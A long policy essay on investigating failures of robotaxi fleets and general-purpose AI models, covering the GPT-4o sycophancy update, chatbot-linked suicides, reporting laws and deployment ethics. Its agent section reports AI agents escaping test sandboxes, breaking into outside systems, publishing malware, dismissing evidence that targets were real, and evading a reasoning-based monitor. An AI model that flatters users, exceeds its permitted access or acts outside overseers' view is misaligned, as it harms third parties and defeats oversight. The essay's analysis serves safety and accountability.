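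The agency aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, but that looks optimistic. In September 2026 it was still preparing an advance notice, which only asks for comments and comes before a proposed rule, a second round of comments and a final rule. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* describes a three-year, $5 million consortium with an SAE affiliate to gather data for the standards. Three years from that July 2026 announcement is mid-2029, so to meet its aim the agency would have to write the final rule before the consortium finishes.

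Unlike inspectors, tests cover only foreseen situations, and a company can tune its software to pass them. Before the fall of 2025, a regulator might well have left a bus seen from a driveway out of its tests. Investigators can find such a case after the first near miss, but without a binding standard, companies may not act on the findings. No one was obliged to follow recommendation H-17-41, which would have kept Autopilot off the road in Delray Beach.

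The American plan would work best if NHTSA used NTSB findings to update the tests. NHTSA could commit to deciding within a year whether to add each new failure scenario, and to publishing its reasons when it declines. Companies would also have to repeat the tests for every major software release, as they would for a recall remedy.

Until the standards exist, NHTSA has to rely on its defect powers. The agency says that following up on crash reports contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026. Fischer writes that, under the national strategy, a traffic violation by an automated vehicle may also be evidence of a safety defect. To get a response, a city or school district can therefore send NHTSA the citation and the video and ask whether the rest of the fleet would do the same.

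## Incident investigation for general-purpose AI models

In the spring of 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By default they talked to copies of one model, GPT-4o. A general-purpose model like this, which can do many kinds of task, resembles a fleet of robotaxis in some ways. A fault in the model can show up in any copy, and the developer can replace all the copies on its servers within about a day.

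Harm from a chatbot is harder to investigate than a vehicle crash, which has a time, a place and usually witnesses. Someone who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot may act on it weeks later, and nobody else may know about the conversation. The cause is also harder to establish, because the person decides what to do with the advice. And people use the model for almost anything, so it has no operational design domain that separates the situations its developer tested from the rest.

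Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can then keep a copy, and the developer can't update that copy, roll it back, read its logs or take it back. The developer can only publish a better version and warn people about the old one.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

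OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

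Changing the weights of the signals can make a flattering answer outscore an honest one. Suppose, as an invented example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and user approval has 10%, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.63. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64.

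Before the launch, OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and some expert testers said the new version "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI launched it and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check because it relied heavily on whether people liked the answers, and the update had trained the model to please them.

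OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted five days, compared with eight weeks between Waymo's first known school-bus violation and the last car getting the update. OpenAI had a usable earlier version, and the fault was common enough for many users to notice. A fault that appeared in one conversation in a million could have stayed in the model for months.

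The software developer Simon Willison criticized OpenAI's short first public explanation as "relatively thin", but compared the longer account of May 2 to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails (Willison, 2025). In the longer account, OpenAI describes the warning signs and admits the bad decision, but gives no figures for how much more sycophantic the model had become and doesn't say whether it had looked for users who came to harm.

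In April 2025, OpenAI failed to block a launch over a model's bad behavior. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let bad behavior block a launch even when the measurements looked good. In September 2026, it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model tended to deceive users, according to Smalley and Greig (2026) in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*.

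### Deaths after chatbot conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged his plans and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages about self-harm without anyone stepping in. In its November court response, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards. Even if that is right, a model that repeatedly gives good advice can still give dangerous advice at a critical moment.

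He died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so that update can't have contributed. The rollback restored an earlier version of the model his parents blame. As with Waymo's construction-zone fault, a rollback helps only if the earlier version didn't have the problem.

On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, but it has not admitted that this caused this death. Tests that use single questions would miss this weakness. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, about 1.2 million people at the time, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

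The best-known early ruling came in another case, Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Google and Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters. Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in Florida in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go forward, including claims that the app was a defective product, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Courts assume at that stage that the allegations are true, so the judge did not decide what caused the death. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide that question in Garcia's case.

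Counting deaths among users won't settle it either. Every user had the sycophantic update for about four days. The worldwide suicide rate is about nine per 100,000 people a year, and at that rate ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would have about 490 suicides in any four days, even if the chatbot had no effect. If the update raised the rate by 1%, there would be about five more deaths. Even complete death records couldn't reveal that increase, because chance alone can move a total of this size by more than 40 in either direction.

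To investigate a dangerous answer, engineers can restore the exact model version, rerun the conversation many times from the moment before that answer, and count how often it comes back. They can then repeat the test on other versions. These tests measure how often the model fails, but not whether the answer changed what the person did. To study that, researchers would need to compare similar users before and after a change to the model and link their conversations to health records, which raises serious privacy problems.

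Investigators also need complete transcripts. OpenAI argued that the Raine complaint quoted selectively, and gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. Sealing them may well have been necessary to protect Adam Raine's privacy, but it means the public can't check either side's account.

OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025, and in November Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended chats. The ban works only if Character.AI can tell who is under 18, just as Waymo could avoid flooded streets only if it could predict where they would be. OpenAI also reported that an updated model gave the desired response in 91% of test conversations about suicide, up from 77%. Testers chose those conversations for their difficulty, so the failure rate in actual use is probably well below 9%. But if the model failed even one in 1,000 of the 1.2 million people, that would be 1,200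 people a week.

### Agents that broke into outside systems

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched their old records and found further break-ins.

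| | Anthropic's first three incidents | OpenAI and the Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | From April 2026 | June 19, 2026 |
| Company finds it | July 24 | By August 12 |
| Company notifies those affected | July 27 | September 10 |
| First public account | July 30, from Anthropic | September 23, from Australia's prime minister |

The Anthropic dates come from *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude models were doing exercises that required breaking into a fictional company's computers. They had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published malware in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, a sensible stand-down that did not harm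 its customers.

An OpenAI agent got into the Medicare portal while researching medical spending. It retrieved non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. The breaches happened during internal training and evaluation, according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). A reporting rule limited to released products would therefore not have applied to them or to the Anthropic cases.

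The victims were unlikely to report these incidents themselves. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed anything. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that an OpenAI executive agreed the Medicare breach might never have become known if the company hadn't sent its email.

OpenAI waited four weeks after documenting the breach because it wanted to give Australia a full account. The executive later said it was better to inform people even with partial information. NHTSA's crash-reporting order already requires companies to report crashes before they have all the information.

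The notice was then delayed on the Australian side. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office didn't hear about it for nine days. Governments could avoid such delays by giving AI companies a contact who is on duty at all hours.

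Anthropic notified people much faster, but it later had to revise its explanation of the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had been told they were in a simulation and kept writing that they believed it. In September it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, dismissing strong evidence that the systems were real, and had recklessly pursued the task.

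Its engineers reached this conclusion partly by restarting the recorded runs at chosen points and editing the evidence given to the model. Making it clearer that the environment was real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had also been somewhat reassured that its newest model stopped on its own after identifying its target as real. When engineers reran that moment, the model usually carried on. A model can respond differently each time, so a single good outcome is very weak evidence.

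A separate incident also suggests that the misconfiguration wasn't the whole problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for its own tests. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

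The failure can look rare or common depending on the situation. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search were part of an incident, or about one in 23,500. But when Anthropic built a simulation resembling the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models still did so about 30% of the time.

Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause in its training. It tightened its test environments and added live monitoring that reliably catches the behavior. A separate monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it would have classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. OpenAI cut off live internet access in the research environments involved and said its current monitoring would have alerted staff to the Australian activity.

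Searching old records takes a lot of work. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, and the company found a fourth incident, from January, only after assembling material for an outside investigator. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data and had notified more than 100 organizations.

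### What the law requires companies to report

Three laws require developers of the most powerful models to report some incidents. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December with agreed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the companies that sign it.

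| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of weights; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | Death, other serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious security breach |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for security breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
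| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | New office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Applies from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with fines possible a year later |

California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, but its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary each year starting in 2027. EU officials must protect trade secrets in the reports they receive.

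California's reporting triggers would probably not have covered any of the cases described here. The state counts harm as catastrophic when a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A model's deception is reportable only if it undermines the developer's controls, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe. The Medicare breach injured nobody, and a suicide after a long conversation isn't clearly a case of losing control of a model.

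After OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as their own message board, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover such events. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the incident doesn't fit neatly into the EU code's categories either.

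The EU code comes closest to covering the chatbot deaths, because it calls for a report when a company reasonably suspects that its model led to a death. But a company that doesn't look into a death may never suspect its model, which gives companies an incentive not to investigate. Carmakers that choose not to collect crash data have the same incentive.

Voluntary disclosure covers some of the near misses that the laws leave out. For example, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026. But OpenAI sets its own reporting criteria and can change them, and a company under commercial pressure may stop publishing. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told its parliament they would welcome it.

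A better reporting trigger would cover any unauthorized access to an outside system, whether or not the model had been released or anyone was hurt. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim) similarly defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm. The affected organization should get a short notice within a day or two, and the regulator could wait longer for an explanation of the cause.

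### An independent investigator

The closest equivalent to an NTSB investigation of these incidents is a private one. In September 2026, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the four break-ins. The agreement gave METR eight weeks, with a possible extension, and let employees share confidential information. The prospect of outside review had already helped, since Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing transcripts for METR.

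In October Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its own risk assessments. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. The terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) allowed Anthropic to block the review or remove any part of it, although it removed nothing.

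*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges is right that METR can't force Anthropic to do anything, but the NTSB can't force companies to change either, so this doesn't make METR's work useless. However, the NTSB has a legal right to investigate and publish, whereas METR has those rights only by contract.

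A public investigator would need the same rights in law, including power to:

- order a company to stop deleting records,
- obtain logs, training records and internal messages,
- run the exact model version involved, including unreleased models, and
- interview staff and outside testers.

The investigating body would publish its findings without assigning blame. To protect people who come forward, it could keep their reports confidential and bar employers from punishing them. California already protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers. As with driverless cars, the company itself should get less protection.

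The US government set up a similar body for cybersecurity in 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined major hacks but couldn't compel anyone to give evidence. The administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025 while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into US phone companies. An AI board created by executive decision would be just as easy to shut down, so Congress would need to establish it by statute.

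One practical objection is that copying a model's weights for investigators would create another target for thieves, but the investigators could work on the company's own machines, as METR does. Another is that user conversations are more sensitive than video of a street, so investigators should normally need consent, a court order or a request from the family to read a named person's chats.

Finding experts is a harder problem. Most people who can investigate frontier models have worked at the companies that build them or know people there, and those companies pay far more than a government agency could. The board could borrow specialists for each case, as long as they had no financial interest in the company under investigation. It would also need psychiatrists and epidemiologists, since an expert in machine learning can't judge what contributed to a suicide.

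Investigations also need to be fast. By September 2026, less than two months after disclosing the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic was testing two newer models for the same behavior. An investigation as slow as the NTSB's in Austin would finish after most people had stopped using the model. The board should publish the established facts within about a month and give its recommendations as soon as they are ready. A longer inquiry would still be worthwhile for problems that outlast any one model, such as a launch process in which the developer ignores its expert testers.

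### Which fleet procedures carry over

| Procedure | For a general-purpose model |
|---|---|
| Copy the records before changing anything | Unchanged, but include the system prompt, the user's stored memory and the results from any tools |
| Notify people before the cause is known | Unchanged |
| Correct early statements | Unchanged |
| Restrict the dangerous situation | Needs redesign, because users can bring the same problem to the model in countless forms |
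| Compare stopping with continuing | Needs redesign, because there is no equivalent of the human death rate per mile |
| Update every copy | Unchanged for models on the developer's servers, impossible for published weights |
| Count clean encounters after the fix | Needs redesign, because the harm may be invisible |

Unlike Waymo, which had few clean encounters, a chatbot has many clean conversations. By the rule of three, it takes about 3 million clean conversations to rule out a rate of one dangerous answer per million. If 500 million people each have at least one conversation a week, that many conversations take place within about an hour.

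Investigators can't easily tell which conversations were free of failures. Suppose an automated checker wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. Across 3 million conversations, it would produce about 3,000 false alarms, and staff would have to read every flagged conversation to find perhaps three real failures. The checker will also miss some dangerous answers, especially those that look harmless until somebody acts on them.

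A company would therefore have to combine several kinds of evidence. It could rerun the original incident many times on the new version, test long conversations as well as single questions, and have outsiders check a sample of real conversations with names removed. It could also give families, doctors and affected organizations an easy way to report harm, and count those reports separately for each model version. This evidence could show when an update had made a known failure more common, though it would not give an accurate rate of deaths.

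## Whether failures may be discovered in public use

When a fault appears only after release, people outside the company bear some of the harm. Companies defend this with three claims that are easy to confuse:

1. Some failures will appear only in use, however much a company tests.
2. Releasing the system is justified anyway, because it does more good than harm.
3. Release is an acceptable way to find the failures.

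The first claim is true, because a fault that appears once per 20 million miles will escape most test programs. But a system with undiscovered faults may do more harm than good, so the second claim needs its own evidence. Someone can also accept the first two claims and reject the third. Doctors prescribe new drugs knowing that some side effects are too rare to show up in trials, but regulators don't let a manufacturer skip the trials and learn about common side effects from its customers.

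### The cost of waiting

The best-known case for early deployment is Kalra and Groves's RAND report *The Enemy of Good* (2017). It compares allowing driverless cars on the market once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves's *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017) describes the model, which calculates deaths with and without driverless cars. The user chooses the main inputs, including how fast people adopt the cars, how fast the cars improve and how much safer ordinary cars become, and the model does not predict any of them.

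Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios. Early deployment saved more lives in the short term in most of them, and in the long term in all of them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two examples:

| | Early launch | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| About 90% better by | 2035 | 2040 |
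| 80% of US miles by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

A simple formula explains most of the difference:

lives saved in a year = deaths expected without driverless cars × their share of miles × their safety advantage

If 50,000 deaths are expected each year, cars that are 10% safer and drive 2% of the miles save 100 lives a year, while cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles save 36,000. If adoption and safety both rise in a straight line, the formula gives nearly the same ratio between the two examples as RAND's model does. Only about 7% of the lives saved by the early launch are saved before 2035, while the cars are still improving.

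The formula can also separate the benefit of faster learning from the benefit of earlier adoption. Suppose that early launch doesn't speed up improvement, so the cars become 90% safer only in 2040, as in the waiting example. The early launch then saves only 2% fewer lives than it would with faster learning. Nearly all of its advantage comes from people starting to switch 20 years sooner, so the example supports the second claim well but offers very little support for the third. Learning would matter much more if the cars could never get that good without public use. Kalra and Groves consider it implausible that the cars would improve rapidly without widespread deployment.

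Critics have questioned the inputs. Joyce Pressley, an injury epidemiologist at Columbia University, told NBC News that the projected savings seemed high because the nation's vehicles take decades to replace (NBC News' *There May Be One Million Reasons Self-Driving Cars Make Sense*). She looks right about the pace so far, since Waymo's fleet drives about 200 million miles a year and Americans drive more than three trillion. RAND's article also repeats the claim that human error causes over 90% of crashes, but Koopman (2023) told a House committee that the NTSB's chair had refuted a similar claim. Removing the human driver also makes new kinds of error possible. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded the self-driving company Nuro, and said he had no influence on the work.

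In practice, nobody could have applied the 10% threshold. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a fleet would have to drive about 51 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that its death rate was 10% below the 2013 human average. At Waymo's current mileage, that would take almost 250 years. Kalra told a reporter, "No one yet knows how we will demonstrate that level of safety" (Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*). Showing a 10% reduction in injury crashes takes far fewer miles, about 150 million at the human rate in Waymo's comparison, but a fleet would still have to drive them on the road.

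A modest average improvement in safety can also come from a feature other than the automated driving. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a car whose automatic emergency braking makes it much safer and whose automated driving then makes it somewhat more dangerous. The car is still safer than the average vehicle, but it would be even safer with the automated driving off. The paper cites an analysis of one driver-supervised system in which the adjusted crash rate was 11% higher with the automation on. Lawmakers could require the emergency braking without the automated driving. Safety advocates such as Chase, in testimony to the Senate, have argued that driver assistance can prevent crashes now.

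This dispute no longer applies to Waymo's cars for ordinary injury crashes. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* reports that in April 2024 the Association for Computing Machinery warned policymakers not to assume that fully automated vehicles will necessarily reduce injuries and deaths. That warning still holds for companies that don't publish data comparable to Waymo's.

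### Does public driving speed up improvement?

Kalra has compared driverless cars to new human drivers, who get a license at a fairly low standard because they need to be on the road to become good. Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* quotes her as expecting the cars to improve by meeting "all sorts of weird scenarios". The analogy is limited because a new driver usually practices with an adult in the car first, and because an individual's bad habit affects one car, while a fleet's affects thousands.

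Waymo's record is a rough test of whether a fleet gets safer as it drives more in public. Its reduction in injury crashes was 80% over the first 7.1 million miles and 82% over 271 million, so the average barely changed as total mileage grew nearly fortyfold. The fleet moved into new cities during that time, which may have hidden some improvement. In addition, other drivers cause many of the remaining crashes, and better software can prevent only some of those.

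Learning is easier to see in particular faults. Waymo's known school-bus violations in Austin fell from about 1.5 a week to none since March 2026. But a software release during public service had introduced that fault, so much of the learning was Waymo fixing its own mistake. Its cars also kept entering closed freeway lanes after months of experience and a recall. Public driving gives engineers examples to study, but they still have to find the right cause.

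### Consent

Pedestrians near a robotaxi, unlike its passengers, have not chosen to use it. *Mutual Benefit* (2024), a paper on sharing data from driverless cars, points out that companies testing on public roads are in effect experimenting on everyone they pass. Such testing fits the definition of research in the Common Rule, the main US regulation protecting people in federally funded studies. It is less clear whether passers-by count as human subjects under the rule, and the rule usually wouldn't cover a privately funded company anyway, so the objection to testing on them without their consent is mainly ethical.

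The security expert Bruce Schneier published a similar objection in *AI vs. Human Drivers*. If somebody dies in a drug trial, the manufacturer can't avoid the rules by arguing that people would have died of cancer anyway. Schneier called both this argument and the statistical argument for the cars "compelling", and expected public policy to be hard to settle.

One reply is that nobody asks pedestrians to consent to human drivers either. Society uses licensing laws to decide who may drive. *Mutual Benefit* offers a better reply from emergency medicine. Researchers may test treatments on patients who cannot consent, such as people with severe head injuries, if they first consult the community and meet other safeguards. For driverless cars, approval by public authorities could serve much the same purpose as these safeguards.

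That reply depends on the authority being able to refuse. California's DMV can bar a fleet from the freeway and has done so. Austin's school district represents the children at its bus stops, but it could only ask Waymo to pause, and Waymo declined. The medical rule also requires that the research could directly benefit the patients. For a pedestrian, meeting that standard depends on whether the robotaxi is safer for her than the human driver it replaces, which the average for all road users doesn't show.

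### Who bears the risk

Koopman and Widen ask readers to imagine that driverless cars cut traffic deaths by half, but that everyone the cars harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubted that people would accept a car that saved 1,000 occupants and killed 100 more pedestrians, even though 900 fewer people would die overall.

European advisers have proposed rules against such shifts. A report for the European Commission, cited by Reed et al. (2021), would require at minimum that automated vehicles not increase physical harm to their users or others on the road. According to Koopman and Widen, the report applies this to each category of road user and also suggests that the vehicles should help correct existing inequalities in risk.

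Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that cars divide risk among road users even in ordinary traffic, and can't avoid doing so by simply braking. For example, when a car passes between a cyclist and an oncoming truck, moving toward the truck protects the cyclist but puts the passenger at more risk. A human driver chooses the car's position in the lane by instinct, while a company chooses once for the whole fleet and can write down its reasons.

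A utilitarian would reply that the 900 people saved in Goodall's example matter as much as anyone else. That is a serious argument if the occupants can't be saved without the extra pedestrian deaths. Usually they can, because a company can repair the fault or keep its cars out of the situation where it occurs. When protecting a small group would cause more deaths elsewhere, the decision is hard, and a regulator should make it openly.

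Deployment may also transfer risk from future road users to present ones. If a company releases cars that drive worse than humans on the grounds that they will improve, people die now for the benefit of others later. Kalra and Groves don't propose this, since the cars they consider are already 10% safer than human drivers at launch. But nobody can measure a 10% difference in advance, so a regulator applying their rule would sometimes approve cars that were worse.

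### A good average and a known hazard

*How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* argues that average safety is too abstract to settle whether a fleet is acceptable, and that companies need to deal with "risk hot-spots" such as stopped school buses. Koopman and Widen add that people will object to a pattern of harm that a company could have prevented at reasonable cost, even if total harm falls.

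The reader who challenged Koopman's article on the school-bus incidents also pointed out that most people commit ten or more moving violations a day. Human driving is the right comparison when deciding whether the fleet should operate at all, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether the company may leave a particular fault in place. A person who has driven safely for 30 years still has to stop for the next school bus, and the good record doesn't make stopping any harder.

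The fleet's average safety record is a better defense while the company is working on a repair and cannot practically avoid the hazard in the meantime, because the only alternative is to stop the service.

### How much testing finds beforehand

Supervised driving finds common faults and misses rare ones. For a fault that appears at random, the Poisson distribution gives these chances of seeing it at least once:

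| Average miles between events | Chance of finding it in 1 million test miles | In 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 20 million | 5% | 63% |
| 200 million | 0.5% | 10% |

Engineers can stage a rare situation on a closed track or in a simulator instead of waiting for it to occur on the road. They can test a stopped school bus 200 times in a few days, with different lights, lanes and approaches. But someone has to think of the situation first, so the faults discovered in public use should mostly be ones that are both rare and hard to imagine.

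A human supervisor may not prevent a fatal failure during testing. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 had a human operator, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB found that the software's design had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber could have anticipated such crossings before testing on public roads.

Stopped school buses were also foreseeable. Every state requires drivers to stop for them, and Waymo had already built a feature for dealing with buses. A year before Waymo's violations, Koopman and Widen published an example of children at a school bus, inspired by an earlier crash involving a Tesla.

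The fault itself was less obvious because it lay in the prediction software. Before its origin was public, Koopman asked why Waymo had not known about the fault if it was old, and how it had passed validation if it was new. The fault came with the August 2025 release, so the second question applies. A rough estimate puts Austin's rate at about one violation in 67 encounters. At that rate, 200 realistic test encounters would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one violation.

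Waymo may have run such tests without reproducing the right conditions. A bus partly blocking a driveway, as in Atlanta, is much harder to think of than a bus stopped ahead. But by its own account, the company encountered thousands of school buses a week, so it had plenty of recordings to build tests from. The evidence suggests that Waymo should have caught the basic failure, but it is less clear whether it should have caught the Atlanta case.

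Large disruptions were foreseeable too. Koopman and Widen warned in 2024 that an event affecting hundreds of cars at once, such as a power outage that knocks out traffic signals, could cause many severe accidents. In December 2025 a blackout in San Francisco left Waymo cars stalled at intersections without working signals.

These cases can't show what share of faults testing finds, because outsiders mostly learn about the ones testing missed, while records of those engineers caught stay inside the company. To measure that share, a regulator would need a list of the serious faults in each release, with when and how each was found. The regulator could also plant known faults in a test version of the software and count how many the company's testers found.

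### Gradual release of AI models

AI companies make the third claim more openly than car companies do. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes "iterative deployment", in which the company releases increasingly capable models and learns from how people use each one. OpenAI argues that if progress is continuous, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The aim, according to its earlier *Planning for AGI and beyond*, is to avoid "one shot to get it right" scenarios by letting society adapt and make mistakes while the stakes are still fairly low.

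OpenAI accepts limits to discovering failures in public use. It tests models before release as well as after, and expects that some future models may be too risky for general use. It might keep such models in controlled settings or give them only to trusted users.

In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said that the approach works best when releases are frequent and each changes little. He doubted that OpenAI's models would fit this pattern. The same objection applies to cars, because lessons from one release apply to the next only to the extent that the two behave alike.

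Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, feared that OpenAI would now demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before holding anything back. OpenAI had attributed its caution in first withholding GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to a belief that progress would come in a sudden jump. Brundage, who had worked on GPT-2's release, said the release was already gradual and had nothing to do with such a belief. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and said no other industry could do it. His claim about other industries is too strong, because companies also test driverless cars among the public, though in California they need a permit.

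A company can release AI gradually by making each model only slightly more capable than the last, or by giving each model to a few people before everyone else. OpenAI's argument mainly concerns the first approach. The sycophantic GPT-4o update was a small change to an existing model, but it reached everyone within two days. OpenAI already had warning signs, so public use mostly confirmed a problem the company could have measured beforehand.

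Staged access can let developers learn much of what they would from a full release while exposing fewer people to failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model revealed failures its tests had missed, and that the company paused access and improved the safeguards before restoring it. This is good evidence for the first claim. It is also evidence against the third claim for failures of that kind, since OpenAI found them without a public release.

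Anthropic decided against releasing Claude Mythos Preview generally because of its large increase in capabilities. It gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity and planned to use what it learned in later releases. When it released a model of that class to the public in June 2026, it set the safeguards conservatively, so some legitimate scientific or security requests would also go to another model, Opus 4.8. It expected this to happen less often as testing continued (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)). Some users get answers from a less capable model at first, which is a minor drawback if the safeguards work.

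A model that is kept internal can still affect the public. Agents from both companies broke into outside systems during training or tests. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further than the company's earlier position. It calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, and describes full safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal OpenAI has not yet reached. This shifts the burden of proof in the direction Brundage wanted, but OpenAI would still be judging its own evidence unless someone outside the company reviewed it.

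### Whether a publicized death delays adoption

Kalra and Groves recognized that early deployment could backfire. Groves warned that if the public was not ready for the first deaths, the technology might go "on ice for 20 years". Kalra concluded that the right point to launch was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

So far, bad incidents have done more to stop individual companies than to stop the technology. Uber suspended testing after the Tempe death and sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Cruise lost its permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, although Autonomous Vehicle International notes that Cruise had used its data to claim large safety advantages over human drivers. Waymo kept growing through both. Tesla kept selling Autopilot after the Williston death. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 500 million in spring 2025 to about 800 million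 that October, even though Adam Raine's parents had sued in August.

These cases are poor evidence of how much faster adoption would have been without the incidents. The Cruise case is especially hard to interpret because California also acted on the company's failure to disclose what had happened. Still, the cases make a 20-year freeze after a single death look unlikely.

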